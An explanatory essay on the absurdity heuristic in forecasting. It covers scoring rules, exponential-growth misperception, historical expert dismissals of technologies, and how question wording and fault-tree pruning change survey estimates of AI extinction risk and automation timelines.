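The blogger Scott Alexander defended the heuristic after using it himself. He had mocked Neom, a Saudi plan for a building as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, mainly for being absurd. A reader objected that Alexander believed in several things that others found absurd, including the risk from AI. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Alexander replied that every argument depends on a judgement of absurdity at some point.

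He imagined having carefully shown that Neom would cost ten times its budget. The argument would still assume that the Saudis can't build things ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could check this against the cost of existing Saudi projects, but only by assuming that the Saudis aren't hiding some amazing construction technology, and his only argument against that would be that it's absurd. People need to question some of their assumptions to avoid being closed-minded, but they would never reach a conclusion if they questioned all of them.

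This seems right, but it justifies less than it may appear to. Although everyone has to stop checking somewhere, they can stop after one step or after five. "The Saudis have no secret construction technology" is a much safer assumption than "this building is too silly to think about", because a lot of experience supports it. Each step of checking replaces a broad judgement about the whole claim with a narrower one that is usually easier to defend.

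Alexander thought a writer could stop arguing once the readers agree. He criticised sceptics who claimed to assess the evidence for extrasensory perception but only laughed at it, because some of their readers had seen studies and wanted an answer to them. The same applies to forecasts of transformative AI. Informed people disagree about them, so calling them absurd doesn't help undecided readers.

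For someone thinking alone, Alexander offered what he called parts of a mediocre answer. One is to keep score. If events that a person gives a 1% chance happen a third of the time, that person is dismissing things too early. Others are to take a second look when a trusted person asks for one, and to check an occasional belief thoroughly even when it seems certain. He also suggested asking why a claim has come up at all. Nobody has any reason to think that a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, so a person can dismiss that guess at once. Neom deserved some thought because a government proposed to spend $500 billion on it. Alexander explained the proposal by the king's megalomania and his subjects' fear of disagreeing with him, but admitted that he disliked explanations that dismiss a claim by faulting the people who make it. Sceptics often dismiss AI forecasts this way,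 by attributing them to a company's need for investment. The company may well have that motive, but it would have it even if the forecast were true.

### Right 99% of the time

Suppose a person hears 1,000 strange claims, of which 10 are true. If they reject every claim, they are right 99% of the time but miss all 10 of the claims that mattered. Alexander told several stories about people like this. In one, which Zvi repeats in a reply, *Rock is Strong*, a security guard works in a building that almost never gets robbed. Whenever he hears a noise, it turns out to be the wind. If he stops checking and assumes every noise is the wind, he will be right almost every time, but there will be no point in employing him.

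Suppose a second person investigates the 1,000 claims and accepts 8 of the 10 true ones, along with 50 false ones. Her accuracy is 94.8%, which is lower than that of the person who rejected everything, and only about one in seven of the claims she accepts is true. Whether her work was worthwhile depends on how much is lost through each kind of mistake. If the claims are warnings, and preparing for one uses 1 unit of resources while ignoring a true one loses 100, then rejecting everything loses 1,000 units. Her method loses 258, with 58 spent on preparations and 200 lost to the two warnings she missed. But if each preparation uses more than about 14 units, rejecting everything loses less. So neither a low hit rate nor the possibility of a disaster is enough to show whether taking strange claims seriously is wise.

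The Brier score would hardly reveal the problem. Someone who gives each of the 1,000 claims a probability of zero scores 0.0100, and someone who gives each 1% scores 0.0099. But strong enough evidence can make a claim with a 1% prior probable, while a prior of zero stays at zero because zero multiplied by any number is zero.

Relying on the shortcut can also create a false consensus. Suppose a government asks five experts about a strange warning and all five call it absurd. Their agreement is strong evidence if each has investigated the warning separately. But if they have all only noticed that such warnings are nearly always wrong, the government has learned only that general fact, which it probably knew already. It should then keep its original probability, but five confident answers may persuade it to lower that probability a lot.

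### Worse than "I don't know"?

Yudkowsky made the much stronger claim that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic had done worse than maximum entropy, that is, assigning equal probability to every possible outcome. For a yes-or-no question, that means answering 50%.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay doubted this. Many developments that looked absurd a century ago have happened, but Yudkowsky had chosen them because they happened. The commenter recalled a list of predictions from 1900, perhaps half of which had come true, and thought the heuristic probably did a fair bit better than maximum entropy, which treats every outcome as equally likely. A half-remembered list is weak evidence, but the objection to how Yudkowsky chose his examples is sound.

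How often would absurd-sounding claims have to come true for Yudkowsky to be right? The answer depends on how forecasts are scored. Another commenter considered someone who gives 1% to claims of which 10% come true, and argued that each surprise costs this person more than the other nine claims gain them. The commenter was using a score that multiplies together the probabilities a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Over ten such claims, of which one comes true, the results are:

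| Probability given to each claim | Calculation | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% ("absurd") | 0.99⁹ × 0.01 | 0.0091 |
| 10% (correct rate) | 0.90⁹ × 0.10 | 0.0387 |
| 50% ("I don't know") | 0.50¹⁰ | 0.0010 |

Someone who dismisses the claims as absurd does about four times worse than someone who knows the correct rate, but about nine times better than someone who always answers 50%. On this score, always answering 50% beats dismissing the claims only if more than about 15% of them come true. On the Brier score, the threshold is about 25%.

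The more confidently someone dismisses absurd-sounding claims, the fewer of them have to come true for that person to do worse than someone who says "I don't know." If the dismisser gives each claim a one-in-a-million chance, it takes only about 5%. Yudkowsky's claim could therefore be right about people who treat "absurd" as "impossible" but wrong about those who treat it as "unlikely." Without a count of how many absurd-sounding predictions came true, his claim about the last few centuries is a guess. His more modest point, that strangeness alone can't justify extreme confidence about the distant future, doesn't depend on that claim.

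### Steady growth that ends somewhere strange

Some forecasts sound absurd only because people are bad at extrapolating exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. If the number of components on a chip doubles every two years, it doubles 25 times in fifty years and becomes about 34 million times larger. That increase would have sounded ridiculous at the start, even though each doubling is fairly unremarkable.

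Psychologists have studied this mistake since Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published an experiment on it in 1975. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), give a typical series:

| Year | 1971 | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 | 1975 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 3 | 7 | 20 | 55 | 148 | ? |

If the trend continues, the index reaches 22,026 in 1980. It grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which is the mathematical constant e. In the 1975 experiment, people's guesses for such series followed a simple pattern. When the true yearly factor was eᵇ, they extended the series as if the factor were

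α × e^(βb)

where α was close to 1 and β, for most people, was about 0.2. In the example b is 1. If α is exactly 1, the person multiplies by e^0.2, or about 1.22, each year and so reaches only about 400 by 1980. This is less than 2% of the correct answer. It is also lower than the answer from adding the last yearly increase, 93, five more times, which gives 613.

Giving people more of the series doesn't solve the problem, according to a later paper, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. Showing them a shrinking series instead of a growing one does help. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students shrinking series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, the typical student's β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter gave nearly correct answers. Timmers and Wagenaar suggested replacing rising figures with falling ones in everyday life, for example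 by reporting how much petrol a dollar buys instead of its price. A technology forecaster could likewise describe the falling cost of a calculation, which approaches zero, instead of the rising number of calculations a dollar buys.

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, called the 1975 study seriously flawed and noted that researchers were citing it more and more. Later experiments using other methods have still found the same bias. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), people estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days in March 2020. Their average estimates rose in almost a straight line, were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7%.

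That result also helps answer an objection to the older experiments. Real exponential growth usually slows, because an epidemic runs out of people to infect and a market runs out of customers. Someone who gives a low answer might understand the mathematics but expect the growth to slow. Timmers and Wagenaar told their students to assume that nothing would stop the trend, but the students may have been unable to ignore what they knew. The people in the coronavirus study were estimating cases over days that had already passed, so an expectation that growth would slow in future can't explain their mistake.

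How well people predict growth also depends on how a graph presents it. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 people extended curves showing the spread of an epidemic. They underestimated most when the vertical axis was linear and the epidemic was already well advanced. They did much better with a logarithmic axis, on which each step up multiplies the quantity by the same amount. Exponential growth looks like a straight line on such an axis, which people can extend fairly well.

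A forecaster who corrects the bias can see where a trend leads if it continues, but must still judge whether it will. Anyone who rejects that outcome as absurd should be able to say at what point they expect the trend to change.

### Rutherford, Fermi and Wright

People who warn against dismissing strange technologies usually mention a few famous mistakes. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, and Yudkowsky, in an essay arguing that there will be no clear warning that artificial general intelligence is near, used the same three. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, largely agreed with their conclusions but looked at how well the three cases support them.

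In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading expert on the atom, called the idea of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine". According to Ord, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning, though Ord adds in his footnotes that historians disagree about the timing and about how much Szilard had worked out. Ord also notes there that Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard and drove him to look for a way to do it, so the prediction helped to bring about its own failure. The footnotes also mention a suggestion that Rutherford privately saw the potential for a weapon and was trying to hide it.

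Aird thought that the link between the remark and the discovery made the error less surprising. A commenter replied that it made the case stronger, because Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that his dismissal would lead to the discovery. The commenter has the stronger argument, since anyone who relied on Rutherford's judgement would have been wrong whatever had inspired Szilard. But if Rutherford didn't believe what he said, the case is evidence about experts' honesty, not their ability to forecast.

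The case also shows a general weakness of confident dismissals. Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that pessimists tend to fix on one way a technology might work, find a step that looks too difficult, and conclude that the technology will never arrive. That conclusion is correct only if every possible route fails, so Szilard needed to find just one that worked to prove Rutherford wrong about atomic energy.

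Enrico Fermi's mistake, if it was one, was much smaller. In 1939 he told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and less than four years later he oversaw the first one. But when someone asked what he meant by "remote", he said ten per cent. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who was present, replied that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it. As Aird pointed out, Fermi's estimate may have been perfectly calibrated, though a single forecast can't settle whether it was.

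His critics had two reasonable replies. The first was that Fermi still thought the reaction was probably impossible, so one of the best-placed people in the world lacked the information he needed only a few years before it was achieved. The second was that an expert who says "remote" when he means 10% misleads his listeners almost as badly as one who gets the number wrong. One commenter applied this second point to AI, where the computer scientist Andrew Ng had compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. If remarks like that stood for a 10% chance, the commenter argued, people ought to take them very differently, but he or she doubted that the experts who make them would give a number anywhere near that high.

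The source for Wilbur Wright's prediction is his own 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, in which he recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The two of them flew in 1903. The story may be accurate, but Wright was recalling a private remark seven years later, in a speech where it made his achievement sound more impressive. Aird suggested that Wright might have invented or misremembered the remark, or made it in a moment of frustration rather than as a considered forecast. A commenter correctly objected that Aird had no evidence for any of these alternatives, but people who use the anecdote as evidence also have very little to show that the remark was a serious forecast.

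Ord also mentioned a "staggering list" of scientists who thought that heavier-than-air flight was impossible or decades away. Yudkowsky linked to such a list, which gave no sources. Aird looked up its first and last quotations. He found support for the first, but found only other pages repeating the last without a source.

Yudkowsky also cited nuclear weapons, which most people first heard of when they read about Hiroshima. Before that, even people who followed science might have thought such weapons were decades away. Aird answered that wartime secrecy explains much of the surprise. Harry Truman learned of the American bomb project only when he became president, and most of the people working on it didn't know its purpose. Meanwhile, the British, German and Soviet governments had their own nuclear programmes. The case shows that a government can hide a technology from almost everyone, which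 is a different problem from experts failing to recognise the evidence available to them.

### How the famous cases were chosen

Even if Ord and Yudkowsky told all of these stories accurately, the stories would be very weak evidence of how often experts are wrong. Aird guessed that both writers either went looking for failures or already knew of some and mentioned those that suited their argument. Suppose that eminent scientists have dismissed 1,000 technologies. They would have made 10 mistakes if they were right 99% of the time, and 990 if they were right 1% of the time. A writer who wanted three or four examples could find them in either case, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is close to 1.

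Four dismissals would be much stronger evidence if the writers had chosen them at random. The chance that all four were wrong would then be about 96% if experts were wrong 99% of the time, and one in 100 million if they were wrong 1% of the time. So the problem is more how the writers found the examples than how few there are.

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's original essay made the same point by quoting the astronomer Carl Sagan's joke that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but they also laughed at Bozo the Clown.

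Aird also noticed that Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had drawn on the same small set of cases. He thought they had probably influenced one another, but said clear examples might be hard to find. He hadn't searched for others, so the overlap is only weak evidence that they are.

The cases do show that an expert's dismissal doesn't guarantee that a technology is far away. Ord's conclusion depends on little more than that. He wrote that such dismissals are a good reason for scepticism but not for betting our lives. That can be true even if experts are right 99% of the time, as the person who rejected all 1,000 claims was.

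### Kahn and Wiener's hundred predictions

A fairer test uses a list written before the outcomes were known. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century. Richard Albright had a panel of technologists and futurists rate all 100 in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). The panel judged fewer than half of them to be good and timely. Coefficient Giving later reviewed *The Year 2000* and considered Albright's method reasonable enough that it saw little point in repeating the work.

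If "very likely" meant even an 80% chance, about 80 of the innovations should have arrived on time. Kahn and Wiener were therefore badly overconfident, and they erred by expecting too much change, the opposite of Rutherford's mistake.

The economist John Kay reached a similar verdict a few years before Albright. In *the future is not what it used to be* (1998), he noted that people still didn't mine the oceans or live in colonies under the sea. Someone who in 1966 had projected forward the historical pace of change in materials, transport, medicines and daily life would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the one large exception, where the same method would have predicted too little. Kay also listed automated grocery and department stores, which were technically feasible but which, he wrote, people didn't want. Such verdicts depend partly on when they are made. Many shoppers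 now order groceries online, so a judge today might grade that prediction more generously.

Andrew Odlyzko's *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* describes the same uneven pattern. Most technology forecasts are too optimistic. Underwater cities and routine helicopter commuting never arrived, but mobile phones and computers succeeded beyond the expectations of some of the people who built them. The absurdity heuristic would have correctly rejected undersea colonies but also wrongly rejected computers. Albright concluded from his results that forecasters should look for sustained trends in the underlying technologies, where growing capability makes new uses possible and falling costs allow more people to contribute. Such trends help distinguish some strange predictions from others. Chips were already on one in 1967, and a forecaster could have asked what comparable trend was making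 undersea colonies cheaper.

The record for AI itself is even less informative. We can't calculate a hit rate like Albright's for the 95 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala analysed, because the predicted event had not happened.

Albright's result can't show how much probability a radical claim should lose for being strange. Kahn and Wiener chose their 100 items because they thought them likely, so the panel's ratings measure how often confident optimists are right. To test the absurdity heuristic, a researcher would need a list of claims that informed people called absurd, recorded at the time and scored later whatever the outcome. The scoring would also have to distinguish late innovations from ones that never arrive. A panel that asks whether an innovation was timely counts one that arrived five years late as a failure, even though people who called it impossible were also wrong.

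Such a list would have to be very long. If 1% of absurd-sounding claims come true, a list of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no true ones (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a researcher who found none could easily conclude that the heuristic never fails. Even a list of 1,000 would probably contain only about ten successes. Most of those would be ordinary inventions such as the mobile phone, and very few, if any, would be transformative.

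## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Researchers often ask people for numerical forecasts about futures they find gripping, absurd or hard to think about. The answers depend partly on what people believe and partly on how the researchers ask. Rewording questions about radical futures has changed forecasts by decades and, in one survey, changed a probability by a factor of 750,000.

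### 5% or 1 in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed 912 college graduates in connection with its 2022 forecasting tournament for experts and superforecasters. The graduates came largely from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote about the tournament with FRI. When FRI asked the graduates for percentages, their median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

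FRI then went back to the same sample with a different form of the question. It first showed people ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in X so that extinction had a "1-in-X" chance. The medians fell enormously:

| Extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", beside examples | Ratio |
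|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In a world of 8 billion people, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 15 million amounts to about 530. A government would set very different priorities depending on which number it used.

The Forecasting Research Institute changed the format and the examples at the same time, so we can't tell from the result how much each contributed. One commenter on its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* thought the format mattered most, because people usually see percentages used for things like elections and "1 in X" used for things like lotteries. Another suspected the examples and proposed a good way to separate the two effects. One group would see the rare events as percentages, and another would see "1 in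 X" with only common events, such as a die landing on five.

In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, FRI's research director, described a partial test in which FRI removed the least likely examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. He said they may have been badly calibrated or may just have been trying to say that the risk is very low. If they only meant "as unlikely as anything you can name", the list largely determined their numbers, which are then a poor guide to the size of the risk.

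The 5% figure may be no more reliable. Karger recalled a podcast interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction and then put the chance at perhaps 15%. Someone who means "small but not zero" can easily pick 1%, 5% or even 15% on a percentage scale, and a survey will record these as very different beliefs.

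At the time of that interview, FRI had not tried the second form on experts or superforecasters. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team but would probably be smaller in both groups, because experts mostly had settled views already and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. This is plausible, but as a reader replied, even a much smaller effect could matter a great deal. An effect of only a factor of 1,000 would turn a forecast of 1% into 1 in 100,000.

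### Finding a better way to ask

People usually treat a very unlikely event as if it had no chance of happening, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with FRI, explained that this makes tiny probabilities hard to study, because asking people about them changes their estimates. Some advocates of precaution conclude that if forecasters can't tell 0.000001% from 0.001%, society should treat the smaller figure for a catastrophe as if it were the larger. One reader objected that people rarely think about chances as small as 0.000001%, so they are probably more likely to say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the reverse.

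Researchers can test different ways of asking a question by using rare events whose frequency they already know. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about one such experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov. After a few hundred people had given forecasts, some ways of asking had produced more accurate answers than others, but Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up.

Karger also tried the method on Rodriguez during the interview. She guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that allergies probably make stings the more common cause of death, and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. So an example can raise an estimate as well as lower it, and can make it more accurate. But Rodriguez could compare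 the two risks because she knew something about allergies. People have much less to go on when they compare lightning with human extinction, which has no base rate. Karger suggested working up to such questions through intermediate ones, such as the chance that a random person will die from lightning in fifty years' time.

The format of a probability also affects how people read a forecast. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may work better than percentages for probabilities below 1%, but warns against comparing "1 in 500" with "1 in 700", because some readers think the larger number means the larger risk. Using the same denominator for both, as in 14 in 7,000 and 10 in 7,000, avoids the problem.

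### Every task and every occupation

Describing what seems to be the same event in different words can also change the answer. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which it calls high-level machine intelligence, and when every occupation will be fully automatable. If an occupation is just a set of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but researchers put it decades later.

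Sarma and colleagues use the 2023 survey, which was the latest when they wrote. AI Impacts published a newer edition in September 2026, based on answers from December 2024, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports its results. These are the years by which the researchers' combined forecasts reach 50%:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
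|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Between the 2016 and 2024 surveys, the forecast date for every task became 19 years earlier, moving from 2061 to 2042. Asking about occupations instead makes the date 56 years later, so the choice of question changes the answer about three times as much as eight years of new knowledge about AI did.

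The wording changes probabilities as well as dates. In 2023 the researchers gave the automation of every occupation a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. A straight line between those points gives about a 15% chance by 2047. In the same survey, the researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task by 2047. Someone asking how likely it is that machines will be able to replace all human labour by that year could therefore quote either 15% or 50%.

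AI Impacts does not fully understand why the gap is so large, but thinks the different definitions and phrasing may contribute. Sarma and colleagues read the occupation question as requiring businesses to put the machines to work, which can take decades. But AI Impacts asked when occupations would become automatable, which depends on what machines could do, not on whether anyone uses them. Some respondents may have misread the question in the same way. Others may think of a task as short and well defined, but of an occupation as including responsibility for other people or the ability to handle whatever comes up.

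An FRI researcher has argued that people can reasonably dispute whether an occupation is only a set of tasks. If an occupation is more than its tasks, the two answers may be consistent. But then "every task" is a weaker milestone than it sounds, and a headline that gives 2042 as the date when machines will be able to replace everyone misstates the researchers' prediction.

Changing the wording doesn't always have a large effect. AI Impacts also asks several versions of a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the version, and DailyAI quotes AI Impacts describing the answers as consistent. In 2024, the mean was 18.3% for the general version and 18.2% for three versions combined, according to Portfolio. This is some evidence that the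 result doesn't depend on small changes in phrasing. However, respondents gave percentages, so the agreement doesn't show how they would have answered if AI Impacts had asked for "1 in X" beside a list of rare events.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had a different objection. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that some of the questions asked respondents to assume that someone will eventually build high-level machine intelligence, which not every researcher accepts. Such questions are legitimate, but a reader must multiply the answer by the chance that anyone ever builds such machines to get the overall chance of a catastrophe. Dietterich declined to take part in the survey because of its questions, so the wording can also affect who answers. In the 2024 edition, only about 10%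 of the researchers AI Impacts invited responded, and nobody knows how many of the others declined for the same reason.

### "Slow", "moderate" or "rapid"

In 2025 FRI set up a panel of experts to make regular forecasts about AI, and one of its first questions described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. In the "slow" scenario, AI rarely solves difficult research problems in a new way, but it can write a song as good as a major label's and do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Household robots can also load a dishwasher in some modern homes. FRI reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which left 49% for "moderate"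 progress.

One critic objected that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, and that the question had no option for less progress than that. The critic cited a Metaculus forecast that comparable household robots would not arrive until mid-2032. One of the report's authors replied that respondents were asked to choose the scenario that would match reality best, so "slow" also covered any slower future. The instructions included a note that people might disagree with the labels, and other questions on the panel covered a wider range of outcomes. The author added that people disagreed even about the present, since some thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

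The critic overstated how close the slow scenario was to AGI, given how little original research AI does in it. The author is also right about "best matching", but that means the 28% includes futures in which AI makes no progress, so it can't be the probability of the slow scenario as described. The labels may have influenced people too. In experiments on probability judgement, the economist Daniel Benjamin and his co-authors found large "bin effects", in which the probability people gave an outcome depended systematically on the categories they were offered. Someone who sees a fairly capable AI described as "slow" progress may take that as a hint about what experts consider normal. Another commenter suggested making the lowest category no significant improvement since 2025, which would have avoided this problem.

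FRI's more serious mistake was to report predicted vote shares as probabilities. It had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. But a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

Suppose Dev is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects the panelists to disagree, with 28% choosing "slow", 49% "moderate" and 23% "rapid". Eva expects the panelists to be unanimous, and gives a 28% chance that they all choose "slow", 49% "moderate" and 23% "rapid". If both report the average share they expect for each scenario, their answers are identical, although Dev gives rapid progress no chance and Eva gives it 23%. Eva might also have answered 100% for "moderate", since that is the single result she thinks most likely.

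FRI asked about votes because it could later compare the predictions with the panelists' choices and reward accurate forecasters, even though no official statistic will settle whether AI progress was "rapid". FRI also has evidence that a related method works. Karger described an experiment to Rodriguez and Harris in which 1,500 members of the public forecast short-range events. People rewarded for predicting superforecasters' answers did about as well as people rewarded for being right, and both groups did better than people with no reward. However, predicting how a panel will vote does not produce a probability, whereas predicting superforecasters' answers does, because those answers are themselves probabilities.

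FRI's author at first defended the use of probabilities, as long as the report added the words "best matching". After criticism from several people, including titotal, FRI had corrected the report by early December 2025. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario.

### Asking in several forms

A careful forecaster answers the same question in several ways before settling on a number. For a rare event, the forecaster might give a percentage, then a number of cases in a million, then say whether the event is more or less likely than some familiar risks. For a technology, the forecaster might give the chance that it arrives by 2045 and, separately, the year by which it has a 50% chance of having arrived. The forecaster should also write down exactly what would count as the event, since someone who gives different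 dates for "every task" and "every occupation" may have two different events in mind.

If the answers conflict, comparing them may show which one to change. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 2%, and accepts that their own chance of dying from lightning is 1 in 300,000, is saying that the first is 6,000 times as likely as the second. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction from any cause at 1 in 15 million is saying that it is less likely than a random newborn becoming US president. Either person may decide on reflection that they don't believe the comparison.

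When the answers still conflict, the forecaster should report the whole range and how they asked each question. An average would hide the disagreement, and the result would depend on which average they chose. The ordinary average of 5% and 1 in 15 million is 2.5%, while the geometric mean is about 1 in 17,000, more than 400 times smaller.

Comparisons between estimates can be more stable than the estimates. In FRI's public survey, the median estimate for extinction from AI was 40% of the median for extinction from any cause when people gave percentages, and 50% when they gave odds. AI researchers' dates for the automation of tasks and of occupations are decades apart, but both moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024. A reader can therefore be fairly confident that these researchers came to expect automation sooner, even without knowing which of their dates to believe.

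## Possibilities nobody has listed

A question about the future covers only the outcomes its writer thought to include, however carefully they worded it. A forecaster's private list of possible outcomes has the same limitation. An unknown unknown is a possibility that matters to the forecast but the forecaster hasn't thought of. Forecasters can't name these possibilities, but they can set aside some probability for them. Most people set aside too little, even after a reminder that their list is incomplete.

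### A car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this using a fault tree for a car that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong into branches, and engineers use it to assess risks like a leak from buried nuclear waste. The car's tree had six named branches and a seventh for all other problems. People estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch accounts for. Some saw the whole tree, while others saw a version without three of the named branches. The researchers told everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

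Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, gave the average answers:

| Cause | Full tree | No starting, ignition or mischief branch | No battery, fuel or engine branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
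| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| *What "all other" needed, to match the full tree* | – | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Removing the starting, ignition and mischief branches should have raised the share people assigned to "all other problems" by 39 percentage points, but it rose by only about 6. People assigned the rest to the branches they could still see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

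In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. Shortening the list of causes therefore made the listed causes seem more important and the failure itself seem rarer. A short list of ways a technology could arrive may similarly lower a reader's estimate of the chance that it will arrive.

Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience made the same mistake. They gave "all other problems" 6% on the full tree and 21.5% on a pruned one, where a consistent answer would have been 44%. Slovic and colleagues' description of them as almost as insensitive as ordinary people seems a little harsh, because about 41% of the missing probability reached the mechanics' "other" branch, compared with 16% for ordinary people who saw the same pruned tree. The groups of mechanics were small (13 and 16 people), but a later study, *Ease of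 Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject adjusted too little, though they were less biased than people who knew less.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people neglect the "other" branch. People may fail to think of causes that aren't shown on the tree, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The evidence favoured the failure to think of causes, with some contribution from unclear branches and none from trust.

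The experiment doesn't show which group was closer to the truth, because the 46.8% comes from other people's answers and Fischhoff and colleagues did not compare it with repair records. People tend to start by giving equal shares to whatever categories they see and then adjust too little, so the full tree may have made starting faults seem more common than they are. But the same tendency also leads them to underestimate "all other problems", which counts as a single category however much it contains.

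Engineers have left important causes off real lists too. The designers of the Browns Ferry reactor in Alabama treated its safety systems as independent, but they had not separated the electrical cables that controlled them, and one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. In 1978, a committee reviewing the US government's main study of reactor accidents was certain that the study had understated its margins of error, but could not say by how much. Similarly, a forecaster who suspects that a list is incomplete usually can't say how much wider the margins of error should be.

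### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, s, which is how strongly the considerations that come to mind favour it. (This is a fact about the person's thinking, unlike evidential support.) The judged probability of A rather than B is

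P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

If A consists of two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Spelling out the parts of A can therefore raise its judged probability, and spelling out the parts of B can lower it.

In the car experiment, suppose the battery, fuel and engine branches have a combined support of 53.3 on both trees, to match their share on the full tree. People gave "all other problems" 14% on the pruned tree, so its support there must have been about 8.7, because 8.7 / (8.7 + 53.3) = 14%. The full tree split the same causes into starting, ignition, mischief and other. Naming three of them raised the group's total support more than fivefold, to 46.8.

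According to *Support Theory*, the effect is weaker when people judge frequencies than when they judge probabilities. This fits the finding that people make fewer conjunction errors when they count cases. But Fischhoff and colleagues still found the effect when they asked for counts out of 100.

Another problem is that the formula makes the probabilities of A and not-A add up to exactly 1, while *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* (Idson, Krantz and colleagues) reports totals both above and below 1. The theory describes the effect of unpacking fairly well, but it doesn't fully explain how people turn evidence into numbers.

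Unpacking doesn't always make an estimate more accurate. Suppose a reader gives everything on a list at least a 1% chance. Someone who lists 100 independent ways for AI to transform society can then get the reader to accept at least a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that one or more will happen, even if none deserves 1%. A sceptic could do the same by listing 100 obstacles.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a similar problem among experts. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, on Jason Collins's blog, describes almost 20 years of research in which Tetlock mostly asked people to rate three possible outcomes of a political or economic event. When experts in his scenario exercises split broad outcomes into more specific ones, the probabilities they gave summed to more than one. CXO Advisory lists this as a danger of open-mindedness, even though open-minded experts were the best forecasters in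 Tetlock's research. Someone who can see how each of several stories might come true may give too much probability to all of them.

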